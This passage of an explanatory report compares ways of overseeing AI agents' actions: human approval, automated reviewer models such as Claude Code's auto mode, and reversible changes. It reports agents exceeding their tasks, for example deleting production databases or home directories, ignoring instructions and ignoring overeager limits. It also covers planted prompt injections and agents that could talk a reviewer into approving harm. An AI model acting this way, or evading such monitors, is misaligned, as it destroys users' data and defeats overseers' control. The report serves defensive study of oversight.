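In *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, 2026), the approver signs the structured request together with a digest of the evidence, a short fingerprint that changes if any of the evidence changes. The digest can prove which measurements, tickets and settings the approver signed for, but the company also has to keep the evidence itself, because nobody can rebuild it from the digest.

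The designs also differ in how they handle changes after the review. *Guarded Commits* ensures that the approved item stays the same, which suits a code change that waits a day before going live. The *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* also compares the live system with the evidence just before acting. If node 1 went down after the engineer approved the drain of node 3, this check could stop the drain, provided the evidence included node 1. The *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* also refuses to act if the policy has changed since the approval, whereas *Guarded Commits* applies the policy in force when the process began. These later checks are more useful for live infrastructure, where conditions can change within minutes.

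The *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* sends only some requests to a person. It scores each one as

*R* = *αB* + *βP* + *γD* + *δI* + *ηU*

where *B* is the blast radius, *P* is any increase in the agent's privileges, *D* is the sensitivity of the data, *I* is how hard the action is to reverse and *U* is the uncertainty in the evidence. The Greek letters are weights that a team sets by replaying past incidents. Restarting a service that stores no data can go through on automatic checks. A change to firewall rules needs human signatures, and the system never lets an agent delete audit logs.

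He and Yu tested a prototype on 500 requests labelled by three engineers, running the set five times. It chose the expected level of review in 96.8% of cases and needed 68.2% fewer human approvals than a queue in which people review everything. The rate of unsafe admissions was 0.4%. The tests ran on a single workstation with simulated targets, so they show that the design can run but are weak evidence of how it would perform in a real outage.

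Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their design on 271,035 past decisions about code changes, translations and writing suggestions. Replaying the record reproduced the reviewed item exactly wherever the original data included it. But the record cannot capture what the reviewer learned elsewhere or show whether they read what was on the screen.

They also measured how often an earlier decision could replace a new review when the recorded context matched exactly. This avoided only 0.9% of reviews for code changes. It avoided 16.8% for translations, but in about a third of those cases the reused decision differed from the human reviewer's actual decision. They then added a rule that let supposedly low-risk translations skip review. About 63% of the resulting decisions differed from the reviewer's, even though each translation had passed the automatic checks for length, terminology and structure.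 A standing approval for "low-risk" restarts could fail in the same way if its definition of low risk omitted something that reviewers normally notice.

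## The case for letting a second model approve most actions

Advocates of automated review would have a second AI model make most approval decisions, judging each action just before it runs. They would keep fixed limits as a backstop and ask people to decide only the rare cases the model can't settle.

### What an automated reviewer adds

An automated reviewer doesn't get tired and answers within seconds, so a repair at 3 a.m. doesn't have to wait for someone to wake up. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in which the company's automated reviewer blocked far more planted dangerous commands than the testers did.

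A model also knows a great many commands, and might well have recognised the danger in the Prisma command that emptied the Supabase database.

An automated reviewer, unlike a fixed rule, can check an action against what the engineer asked for. When the agent entered node-1 by mistake, the automatic checks had no record of the request, which the engineer's message provides. A reviewer given the message "drain node 3" can block an attempt to drain node 1, even if nobody has written a rule about either node.

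Anthropic describes three cases from its own offices in which the reviewer successfully blocked an agent's actions. In one, an agent tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (the units in which Kubernetes runs software) and had queued deletions that would have stopped training jobs on hundreds of AI chips. The reviewer flagged the commands before they ran.

Advocates also compare automated review with what people would otherwise do. Anthropic built its reviewer partly for users who had switched off permission prompts, and for them even an imperfect reviewer is better than none. It may help careful users too, by leaving them few enough requests that they have time to read each one.

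### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's version is called auto mode. It first applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require the user's approval. Auto mode suspends any "allow" rule broad enough to let the agent run any code, such as a rule that permits every Python script, because otherwise the most dangerous commands would never reach the reviewer.

Most reading and most edits to files inside the project folder then go ahead without review. Anthropic reasons that reading can't change anything and that developers can inspect edits through version control, which keeps earlier copies of the files.

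Nearly everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands and calls to outside services. The reviewer first reads the conversation and gives a quick one-word verdict, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it clears the action, the action runs. Otherwise, it reads the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. This second check is slower and uses more compute, so auto mode runs it only on actions flagged by the first.

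Under its instructions, the reviewer must judge an action by what it would do, however harmless the command looks. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer must judge the script. It must also treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. The question "Can we fix this?" does not authorise a fix, and "clean up my branches" does not authorise a mass deletion.

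Anthropic's *permission modes*, part of the product's manual, lists production deployments, database migrations and draining cluster nodes among the actions blocked by default. Another rule covers deleting a data store that the agent did not create and the user did not name, which would fit the volume at PocketOS.

A user can lift many of these blocks by naming both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" doesn't name the branch, so it isn't enough to let the agent overwrite shared code history. "Drain node 3" names the action and the machine, so it should allow the agent to drain node 3 but not node 1.

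After a block, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to look for a safer route without trying to get around the refusal. Auto mode pauses after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. In an unattended run, there may be nobody to ask. The original version ended the run in that case, but the current one refuses the action and lets the agent continue with other work.

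Agents can also delegate work to other agents. This creates a loophole, because the delegating agent's instruction looks like a user request to the agent that receives it. The reviewer therefore checks the task before the new agent starts and the work after it finishes.

### Why the reviewer sees so little

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because an agent could persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision, for instance by writing that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. It also removes tool output, where an attacker's planted text is most likely to appear. A separate program scans that output for planted instructions and adds a warning before the agent reads it.

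This partly answers the objection by Wang and colleagues that text which misleads the agent could also mislead a second model. Anthropic also tried adding the agent's messages and the tool output, which made the reviewer worse at catching overeager actions. Showing the reviewer only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but the reviewer then blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

The drawback is that the reviewer can't check facts that the agent found for itself. Suppose the engineer had written "take the node with the failing disk out of service". The reviewer would see a request to drain node 1 and have no disk report to compare it with. Or suppose the agent correctly asks to drain node 3 just after node 1 has gone down. The reviewer doesn't see tool output, including the status report that shows node 1 is down, so it could approve a drain that leaves one copy running. A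 disruption budget would block that drain, which is a good reason to keep one even with an automated reviewer.

Anthropic now supplies some of the missing facts through software that the agent doesn't control. Before a command that might discard unsaved code changes, Claude Code itself checks whether there are any and shows the reviewer what it found.

The design also gives the user's words great weight. *Permission modes* lists some blocks that a user's approval can't lift, but *Ajar* (2026), which measures how much access various defences leave open, found that auto mode allowed every call tested when the instruction was in the user's message. This is convenient for an engineer who has thought the request through, but it offers little protection to one who asks for the wrong thing. It could also be dangerous if a company's software pastes support tickets into the user's message, because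 a stranger's text would then carry the engineer's authority.

### The March 2026 results

Anthropic tested the reviewer on three sets of actions and published the results in March 2026:

| Test set | Number of actions | What the figures measure | Fast filter alone | Filter and slower check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees' agents | 10,000 | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
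| Overeager actions from real sessions | 52 | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower check can only release actions that the filter has flagged, so it reduces false blocks but adds misses. If 100 of 100,000 actions were harmful, the filter alone would miss about 7 of them and block about 8,500 harmless actions. Adding the slower check would let about 17 harmful actions through but block only about 400 harmless ones, sparing users about 8,100 interruptions.

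That trade-off is probably good for editing code on a laptop, but it is worse for deleting production databases, where failing to block a harmful action does far more damage than blocking a safe one.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified a dangerous action, such as deleting something or overwriting shared history, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The user might have said "clean up the PR" (pull request) without mentioning that this could involve overwriting history. Or the user might have approved a similar action earlier, and the reviewer treated that as permission for the new one. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the instructions, but every fix it found had drawbacks that outweighed its benefits.

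A reviewer that better understood what commands do would therefore still miss most of these cases, because it has to judge what a person's words authorize. That can be hard even for a colleague.

The 17% is also uncertain. It is about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate for similar actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic took the 52 from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes harm that nobody noticed, and a reviewing model might well miss the same things that people do.

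### The August 2026 evidence

By August, Anthropic could compare auto mode with manual approval in real use. It took sessions from May and June that its safety software had flagged for review, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to let the company analyse their data. A model graded each session on how much harm the agent had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Deleting rows from a production database scored 7 out of 10 for harm.

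Anthropic reports that 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level tested.

This is the most relevant evidence for auto mode, because it concerns harm that agents did in real work. But users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval because they were working on riskier systems. The way Anthropic selected sessions could also favour auto mode. If its safety software flags a session because the agent attempted something dangerous, and auto mode blocks the attempt, the session counts as harmless and lowers the auto mode group's percentage. Anthropic did not publish the number of sessions in each group. All the sessions had been flagged, so 2.4% is not the chance that an ordinary session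 ends in serious harm.

Anthropic also arranged outside testing by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo gave Anthropic some of the attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then tested the reviewer again, including on attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

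Across all the attacks, the reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had studied some of these attacks, so the unseen ones are a fairer test. Among those, the reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught, so the improvement extended beyond the attacks Anthropic had studied. Anthropic warns that all these attacks were more malicious than anything its agent would do unprompted, so 7% is not the miss rate for everyday work.

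Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested planted instructions in 72 scenarios, ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But with the permission checks off, an average of only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. Because the agents resisted nearly all the attacks on their own, the test provides little evidence of what the reviewer contributed.

### AmPermBench and ambiguous requests

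The least favourable results come from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), by Ji, Li and colleagues at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich. In April they published AmPermBench, a set of 128 operations requests that are clear about the goal but often vague about its limits. The agent has to delete old code branches, cancel jobs on a cluster, restart unhealthy services or delete stored files.

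The researchers varied how explicit each request was, how many targets it might cover, and whether it concerned a low-risk area or a shared or production one. For every request, they listed which targets the agent was allowed to change and which it had to leave alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attempted each task once in auto mode, in a closed container with simulated commands. It made or attempted 253 changes. Another Claude model judged each change against the list for that request, and a person who checked 50 of those judgements agreed with 44.

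Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 harmful actions (81.0%), partly because many were of a kind it allows without review. The reviewer also missed 64 of the 91 harmful actions that did reach it (70.3%) and blocked 22 of the 69 harmless ones (31.9%).

Auto mode blocked more actions when the stakes were higher, but it was not much more accurate. Its overall false block rate rose from 9.2% in low-risk areas to 34.8% in shared or production ones, while its miss rate fell only from 88.1% to 74.7%. It blocked 13 of 40 harmless service restarts, though this count includes repeated attempts at the same command.

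Auto mode made little difference to the final outcome. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks, a gain of four tasks out of 128. With one attempt per task, this could be chance. Service restarts improved the most, by five tasks, but the reviewer correctly blocked only one harmful action among them, so its correct blocks can't explain most of that gain.

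Ji and colleagues stress that their figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's. Most actions in ordinary traffic are plainly harmless, whereas AmPermBench puts permitted and forbidden targets side by side. In one task, the agent may cancel job-dev-4812-a but must not touch job-dev-4812-s. A reviewer that can't see the list of jobs and their owners has only one letter to go on. The researchers suspect that the reviewer reacts to how many things a command affects instead of checking whether each target is allowed, since it was somewhat more likely to catch broad commands than narrow ones. Differences between the four kinds of task explain part of that pattern.

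So 0.4% is a reasonable guide to how often auto mode would interrupt routine coding, and AmPermBench shows how it might handle a request like "cancel my old jobs" on a cluster that several teams share. Operations work includes both kinds of task. A team could estimate which result better fits its own work by counting how many of its requests name an exact target.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later experiment, suggests that naming the target matters a great deal. Agents attempted 69 kinds of operations task with no approval step. When the request identified one exact target, 67.9% of the runs in which an agent acted were safe and successful, compared with 8.6% when the description was vaguest. The agents acted about equally often whether or not a mistake would affect a shared or production system. The models were small or are now outdated, so newer ones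 may guess less often, but an exact name also gives a reviewer something to compare the command with.

### Tests of newer versions

Anthropic has changed auto mode since April, but there appears to be no published rerun of AmPermBench on a newer version. The reviewer now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default instead of Sonnet 4.6, and it receives more information.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) comes closest to a retest. It tested auto mode, run through the official Claude Code software, on 682 coding tasks in which a careless agent would leak, delete or damage something. Harm occurred in 14.8% of the tasks with auto mode and in 19.7% with no approval. Both the agent and the reviewer were other companies' models, so the study did not test the product that Anthropic sells. The runs without approval also used different software around the agent, which may account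 for some of the gap.

In their other, harder test, the user asks the agent to run a tool that also secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each dangerous task has a harmless version with the same request and command. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks with auto mode, compared with 71.6% without approval. Auto mode also blocked 3.9% of the harmless versions.

A stricter reviewer would not have solved this. The researchers tried a model that read the whole conversation and blocked much more. Harm fell to 17.6%, but the model also blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins, because nothing in the text distinguished the two.

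Evidence of what the command does helped the reviewer. A system called Caper runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace, records which files it changes and shows the reviewer a short report. If the reviewer blocks the command, Caper restores the earlier state. When Caper replaced the built-in reviewer in Claude Code, with the same models, harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%, and Caper blocked 2.0% of the harmless twins.

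Caper can't be applied directly to live infrastructure. An agent can't drain a real node inside a sealed container, and restoring the container would not undo a request already sent to a cloud provider. But a dry run could provide similar evidence by showing the reviewer which services a drain would move. Wu and colleagues produced their report with software the agent did not control, so the report adds facts without the agent's own account of them. The reviewer would still have to be told not to obey any text included in the report from files or logs.

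### The present default and Anthropic's advice

Auto mode began as a research preview, and in August Anthropic started making it the default for individual and team subscribers. Anthropic says it is now the starting mode on every plan when someone opens Claude Code in a terminal or in the VS Code editor. Unattended runs start in manual mode unless someone chooses otherwise, and Claude Code blocks any action in them that needs approval unless it was approved in advance. Manual mode is also the starting mode for organisations that use Anthropic's settings for American health-privacy law. Any administrator can switch auto mode off.

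Even so, Anthropic does not recommend relying on auto mode alone for important infrastructure. In March it wrote that the reviewer was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems. When it announced the new default in August, it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production themselves. It also warns in the current manual that auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

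A team can follow this advice and keep auto mode for other work. One way is to tell the agent "wait until I review before deploying", which the reviewer treats as a reason to block any deployment until the user lifts the restriction. But the reviewer finds that instruction by rereading the conversation, and Claude Code may drop it when shortening a long session. Anthropic recommends a written deny rule for anything that must never happen. For actions that a person should decide, a team can add an "ask" rule, which prompts for approval even in auto mode. Like other rules about shell commands, an ask rule can miss a command worded in an unexpected way, which would then go to the automated reviewer instead.

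## The case for reversible changes and fast recovery

Anthropic's automated reviewer missed about one in six of the overeager actions in the company's March test. Written rules, format checks and tired engineers let other harmful actions through. Advocates of fast recovery assume that some will always get through, so they try to make each mistake affect little, show up quickly and be easy to undo. They argue that a team that has achieved this can drop approval for most changes and keep it for those that nobody could reverse.

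The damage from a reversible mistake depends mainly on how many customers it affects and how long it lasts. A fault that affects 10% of traffic for six minutes disrupts about as many requests as one that affects all traffic for 36 seconds. Approval can only reduce the number of mistakes, but a team can often reduce how many customers a mistake affects, and for how long, without requiring a review.

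### Keeping a way back

A team that keeps its configuration files in version control changes the live system by editing them. To undo a change, it restores the earlier version and lets software apply it. Podala Narasimha wants agents to work this way where possible, because each change is then recorded and can be undone. Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report*, a survey of more than 9,200 technical professionals, found that teams that kept everything needed for production in version control tended to recover faster from failures. But version control usually holds the settings that describe a database, not the customer records inside it, so restoring the settings for a deleted database would create an empty one.

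Recovering records requires a snapshot, a copy of a disk or database at one moment. Software outside the agent should take the snapshot just before a risky change, so that the agent can't skip this step. Restoring a snapshot also removes any data added after it was taken. If an agent corrupts a table of orders at 14:00 and an engineer restores the 13:59 snapshot at 14:30, the company loses half an hour of genuine orders unless it recorded them elsewhere.

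Delayed deletion hides a resource immediately but destroys it only after a waiting period. Railway's 48-hour delay did not cover the interface that PocketOS's agent used, and it had already failed to protect another customer's data. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asked for any copy of a volume from before 20:40 on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the programming interface was permanent. The thread does not mention an agent, and a script could have caused the same loss.

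The delay also applies only to deleting whole volumes. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad reported losing a schema (a named group of tables) inside a live database. The volume still existed, so the delay could not help. Someone replied in the thread that Railway could do nothing unless the customer had made or enabled backups.

Backups protect against an agent only if the agent's credentials cannot delete them. A team can store them in a separate account and give the live system permission to add copies but not remove any. On a developer's laptop, Git keeps a project's history in an ordinary folder inside the project, so an agent that deletes the project can delete the history too. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, add that Git skips any file the user has told it to ignore, and these files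 are often sensitive or very large.

### Keeping a mistake small

*Implementing Technology Change*, by the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), defines a canary deployment as one in which a new version of the software runs beside the old one and takes a small share of the traffic, such as 10%. The share rises as confidence grows. With automatic rollback, software compares the two versions and sends all the traffic back to the old one if the new one does worse. This works only if the software measures the right thing. A version that charges the wrong price, for example, may produce no errors. Some actions also can't be tried on a small scale first. An agent cleaning up 50 idle servers can stop one and wait before stopping the rest, but an agent deleting a company's only database can't limit the deletion to a small share of customers.

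A cap limits how many resources one action may touch. If the cap on drains is one node, a command with a careless pattern that matches all three nodes will fail. The cap should also count actions over time, since an agent in a loop could delete thousands of items one by one. Podala Narasimha recommends rate limits and budgets partly because an agent can, even without an attacker, get stuck in a repair loop that keeps restarting or resizing a service. Caps are useful even for actions that are easy to undo, such as restoring an earlier configuration, which GuardedAct always allowed without review.

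A circuit breaker stops the agent from making changes after a set number of failed repairs, while still letting it read logs. Suppose node 3 has its new disk, but the service won't start there because nobody has formatted the disk. The agent restarts the service, drains the node again and then decides that node 2 must be the problem. Each step looks reasonable and reversible, but draining node 2 would cause an outage. A breaker set to two failures would stop the agent before it drained node 2. The breaker has to count failures across the whole incident, or the agent could reset the count by trying a different command. It should also return the system to its last healthy state where possible, because an agent stopped halfway through a repair may leave the system worse than it was before.

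Researchers have built rollback into agents that operate clouds. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of the field, describes the STRATUS system, whose "transactional no-regression" rule lets it undo an agent's actions. According to the review, the evidence for this and similar practices comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

### Undoing the drain of node 3

Replacing the disk in node 3 takes several steps, some much easier to undo than others. The times below are illustrative, and a large database could take far longer to restart.

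| Step | How to undo it | Time needed | What may stay lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close node 3 to new work | Reopen it | Seconds | Nothing |
| Stop the copy on node 3 | Reopen the node and start the copy again | About a minute | Requests the copy was still handling |
| Take out the failing disk | Put it back | 15 minutes, if a technician is on site | Everything on the disk, if it no longer starts |
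| Erase the old disk | Not possible | – | Any data with no other copy |

The order matters because the disk has to go back in before the copy can start. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) proposes a general method for this that Garcia-Molina and Salem published in 1987. Each step in a long process has another step that compensates for it. If the process fails partway, software runs the compensating steps in reverse order.

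On this view, the agent could close and empty node 3 without asking, but a person would have to approve erasing the disk. If the agent emptied node 1 by mistake, monitoring software could detect the mistake and reopen the node, and the copy would be back about a minute later. Customers would notice only if the failing disk on node 3 gave out in the meantime.

The mistake does more harm if node 3 is already empty, because the service then has one copy and needs two. Suppose monitoring takes 30 seconds to raise the alarm and node 1 takes another 60 to recover. If the service gets 1,000 requests a minute and a third of them fail, about 500 requests fail before the second copy is back. Rollback ends the outage but doesn't recover those requests. A disruption budget would have prevented the second drain, so a team would be unwise to give up easy preventive checks just because it can recover quickly.

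### What 290 reports of damaged files show

Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of AI agents misusing access to files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 involved confirmed harm, 49 involved a demonstrated attack, and 83 involved weaknesses that had not been shown to cause harm. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the cases were unrecoverable, 31% were easy to reverse, and 29% took substantial work to reverse. The true share of permanent losses is probably lower, because a user who gets a file back with one command has little reason to report it.

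The researchers traced the causes to the model, the harness and the user, often to more than one of them in the same report:

| Source of the problem | Reports | Common examples |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 168 | Pursuing the wrong goal (76); going beyond the task (50); ignoring an instruction (38) |
| Harness | 218 | Shell commands that got around limits on other tools (77); filters that judged a command by its wording (52) |
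| User's review | 105 | Letting everything run without asking (80); approving a prompt that did not show the command's effects (31) |

In one case, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory instead, because the shell reads "~" as a shortcut for that directory. Agents also seldom noticed the damage. In 68% of the cases where their reaction was known, they carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. This is a problem for any plan that relies on the agent to start the recovery.

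The researchers built a filesystem called YoloFS that makes the damage visible and reversible. When the agent changes or deletes a file, YoloFS puts the change in a holding area. The agent sees the new version, but the real file stays as it was until the user accepts the change, which the agent cannot do itself. After each command, YoloFS saves a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed, so the agent can return to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong. Reading a secret cannot be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens sensitive locations, whatever command it uses.

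The first test had eleven tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage. In one, a code formatter also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 failed to prevent the damage in ten tasks and stopped to ask the user in the other. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. It accepted the result in the other three, including one where it took a deployment script's deletion of the source code for normal behaviour. The real files survived all eleven tasks because the changes were still waiting for the user's approval.

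The researchers did not test whether a user would have caught the remaining three at the final review. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so an unexpected deletion stood out. A list of 400 changed files could be as hard to review as a long series of approval prompts.

The other test used 112 routine file tasks. Claude Code completed 99% of them with YoloFS and 98% without it, while the average number of interruptions per task fell from 0.9 to 0.4. That supports the claim that a team can require fewer approvals once mistakes are reversible. However, Codex completed every task using its own sandbox and also averaged 0.4 interruptions, so YoloFS is not the only way to keep interruptions that low.

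Live infrastructure is harder to protect this way because many changes, such as a restart needed for a repair, have to take effect immediately and can't wait in a holding area. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the same principles could apply to databases and cloud services, but they tested only files.

### Approval boards and failed changes

The best evidence on whether teams can safely use fewer approvals concerns changes made by people, and it predates today's agents. Many companies require a change advisory board, a group outside the team, to approve significant changes. For its *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019*, DORA, a research group now part of Google Cloud, surveyed almost 1,000 people who work in or around software. Respondents whose organisations required approval from a board or senior manager were 2.6 times more likely to belong to the lowest-performing group. The researchers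 found no evidence that this approval was associated with fewer failed changes.

DORA suspected that slow approval leads teams to save up changes and release them in large batches, which do more damage when they fail. Its survey data supported this. DORA recommends that another team member review each change, with automated tests to catch errors early.

Earlier surveys had similar results. In Puppet Labs' December 2013 survey, external approval was associated with much slower delivery and had a negligible effect on failed changes, while teams that used peer review performed better. The 2018 book *Accelerate*, quoted in Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, used the surveys from 2014 to 2017 and also found no correlation between external approval and the rate of failed changes. Puppet's *2020 State of DevOps Report*, based on a separate survey, found that the companies with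 the most effective change management relied heavily on automated testing and much less on manual approval.

The figure of 2.6 is weaker evidence than it seems, because DORA ranks teams partly by how often and how quickly they release software. A board that causes delays lowers a team's rank even if it prevents failures. The finding on failed changes is more relevant, but it is a correlation from a survey taken at one time. A company with fragile systems may have set up a board because its changes kept failing, which would hide any good the board did. The respondents also came through mailing lists, social media and personal contacts, and they estimated their own failure rates. In the 2013 responses, the rate of failed changes did not correlate strongly with any practice, including the use of approval boards.

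The FCA's review, published on 5 February 2021, drew on a sample of financial firms' own records of more than a million changes made in 2019. According to HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021), a law firm's summary, about 1.6% of all changes caused an incident, compared with 3.8% of major ones, even though review boards were one of the main controls on major changes. The boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms they rejected none all year.

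The FCA concluded that this "raises questions" about boards as a safeguard. But major changes are already riskier, and engineers may prepare a change more carefully if they know a board will see it. The rest of the review gives advocates of fast recovery mixed support. Firms that frequently released small changes had fewer problems, but so did firms whose approval and oversight arrangements had been in place longer. The FCA also warned that peer review and manual testing are prone to human error. Firms that did more of their work in the DevOps style had slightly more failed changes, although the main sample of 23 firms was too small to support a conclusion.

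Emergency changes are closer to what a repair agent does. In the FCA's data, firms made over 33,000 of them, with some of the usual checks sped up, and 1.5% caused a new incident. That is slightly below the overall rate, but staff may not have logged a new incident when one was already open.

The research is a good reason not to respond to an agent accident by adding a distant committee, but it provides little evidence on whether a team should let an agent drain nodes without an engineer's approval. An engineer who knows the service and gets the request on a phone is very different from a board that meets weekly. That engineer is more like the peer reviewer DORA recommends, and DORA also advises teams to flag high-risk changes for extra scrutiny.

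### What recovery cannot restore

Leaked data is the clearest example of harm that backups can't undo. Secrets leaked in 17% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks that Zhong and colleagues analysed. A company can replace a leaked password, but it can't make a customer's leaked medical records private again. An agent that can both read sensitive data and send messages outside the company therefore needs limits that prevent leaks.

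Payments are only partly reversible. If an agent charges a customer twice, the company can refund the extra charge, but the refund is a second payment, and the customer may miss rent before it arrives. Customers also can't get back the time they lose in an outage. The PocketOS outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's entry on it, and recovering the data didn't help customers who had already arrived at a rental desk that had no record of their booking.

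Recovery also depends on someone noticing the problem in time. In 10% of the file reports where the researchers could tell when the user discovered the harm, the user discovered it only later. A 48-hour delay that starts at 5 p.m. on a Friday ends at 5 p.m. on Sunday, before most office staff are back. Gradual corruption is worse, because new backups copy the damage and may eventually replace the last good one.

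Backups may also fail when someone needs them. In DORA's 2019 survey, only 40% of respondents said their organisations tested disaster recovery at least once a year. Those tests included switching to another data centre, which can succeed even if the backups are unreadable. A team that wants to let an agent change a database without approval should first restore a backup onto a spare machine, check the records and time the process. If the process takes six hours and the business can survive only one hour without the database, the change still needs approval.

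## Do people catch dangerous actions when asked to approve them?

If a team cannot restore a database in time, a person should have to approve any change that might destroy it. This requirement protects the database only if the person refuses harmful requests, and experiments from 2026 suggest that people often approve them.

### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command each

Anthropic published the largest of these experiments in August, in the article announcing that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked with the agent in an environment built for the study and answered its permission prompts. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved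 it. The command never ran.

The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, and the rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

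The testers would have added little as a second line of defence. Auto mode missed 116 commands, and they caught only 6 of those.

About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who saw it after 50 or more earlier prompts. Auto mode did equally well throughout. The decline fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Fatigue can't fully explain why testers approved the command, because about five in six did so even early in a session.

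### How far the result carries

Anthropic was studying its own product, and the result supported a decision it was announcing. The article doesn't list the commands, so outsiders cannot judge how obvious the danger was, which heavily affects auto mode's score. In AmPermBench, where requests are vaguer, auto mode missed most of the harmful actions it reviewed. It also let through 11% of the commands in Anthropic's own test, as the blogger Simon Willison noted.

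The published results cover only dangerous commands, so they leave out the false block rate. A reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%.

The testers also had little to lose, because the code wasn't theirs and the environment was built for the study. Approving a command that wipes a throwaway machine may even be reasonable. An on-call engineer, who knows the service and has to repair whatever breaks, would probably do better, but nobody has measured how much better. However, *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that researchers have observed complacency, meaning too little monitoring of an automated system, in experts as well as novices.

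The 13.6% rate therefore doesn't hold for human reviewers in every setting. In a 113-person experiment (Yan, 2026, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*), people asked to approve or block each action separately blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the task, but such actions made up 7 of the 18 requests.

### What a study of on-call engineers would need

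A more relevant study would recruit engineers who are responsible for a live service and send them requests about it during real shifts, including some planted ones. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends testing reviewers with proposals that contain a material error, while software blocks the action before it takes effect. In the failing-disk example, a planted request could be to drain node 1 when the ticket is for node 3.

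Airports already test baggage screeners this way. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds the image of a gun or explosive to the X-ray of a real bag. When the screener spots it, the system immediately reveals that it was a test. Engineers would also need to be told immediately, or a planted request might distract them from a real repair.

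The planted requests would also have to be rare, because people miss a larger share of targets when there are fewer to find. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. A study in which every third request was dangerous would make the engineers look more vigilant than they are at work.

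Researchers would also have to count refusals of harmless requests and delays to repairs. They would need to plant requests that any informed engineer would refuse, because otherwise a study would count some differences of opinion as misses. When reviewers labelled 125 agent actions for *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), they agreed only moderately on which were risky, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

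The hardest requirement is collecting enough answers. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026) reports a real deployment in which eight on-call engineers took weekly turns over two eight-week phases. One planted request a week would have produced 16 answers. Researchers would need many teams, because distinguishing a detection rate of 15% from one of 30% takes about 120 answers in each group by the usual statistical standards, and more if the same people answer repeatedly.

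### What approval rates can show

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them approve by reflex, though it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a careful reviewer and a careless one can both approve 97% of requests. If 2 of 1,000 requests are harmful, a reviewer who reads everything might refuse those 2 and 28 others that seem unnecessary, while one who refuses 30 at random would probably miss both harmful ones.

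The figure also omits actions that never produced a prompt. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had switched off permission checks at some point or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

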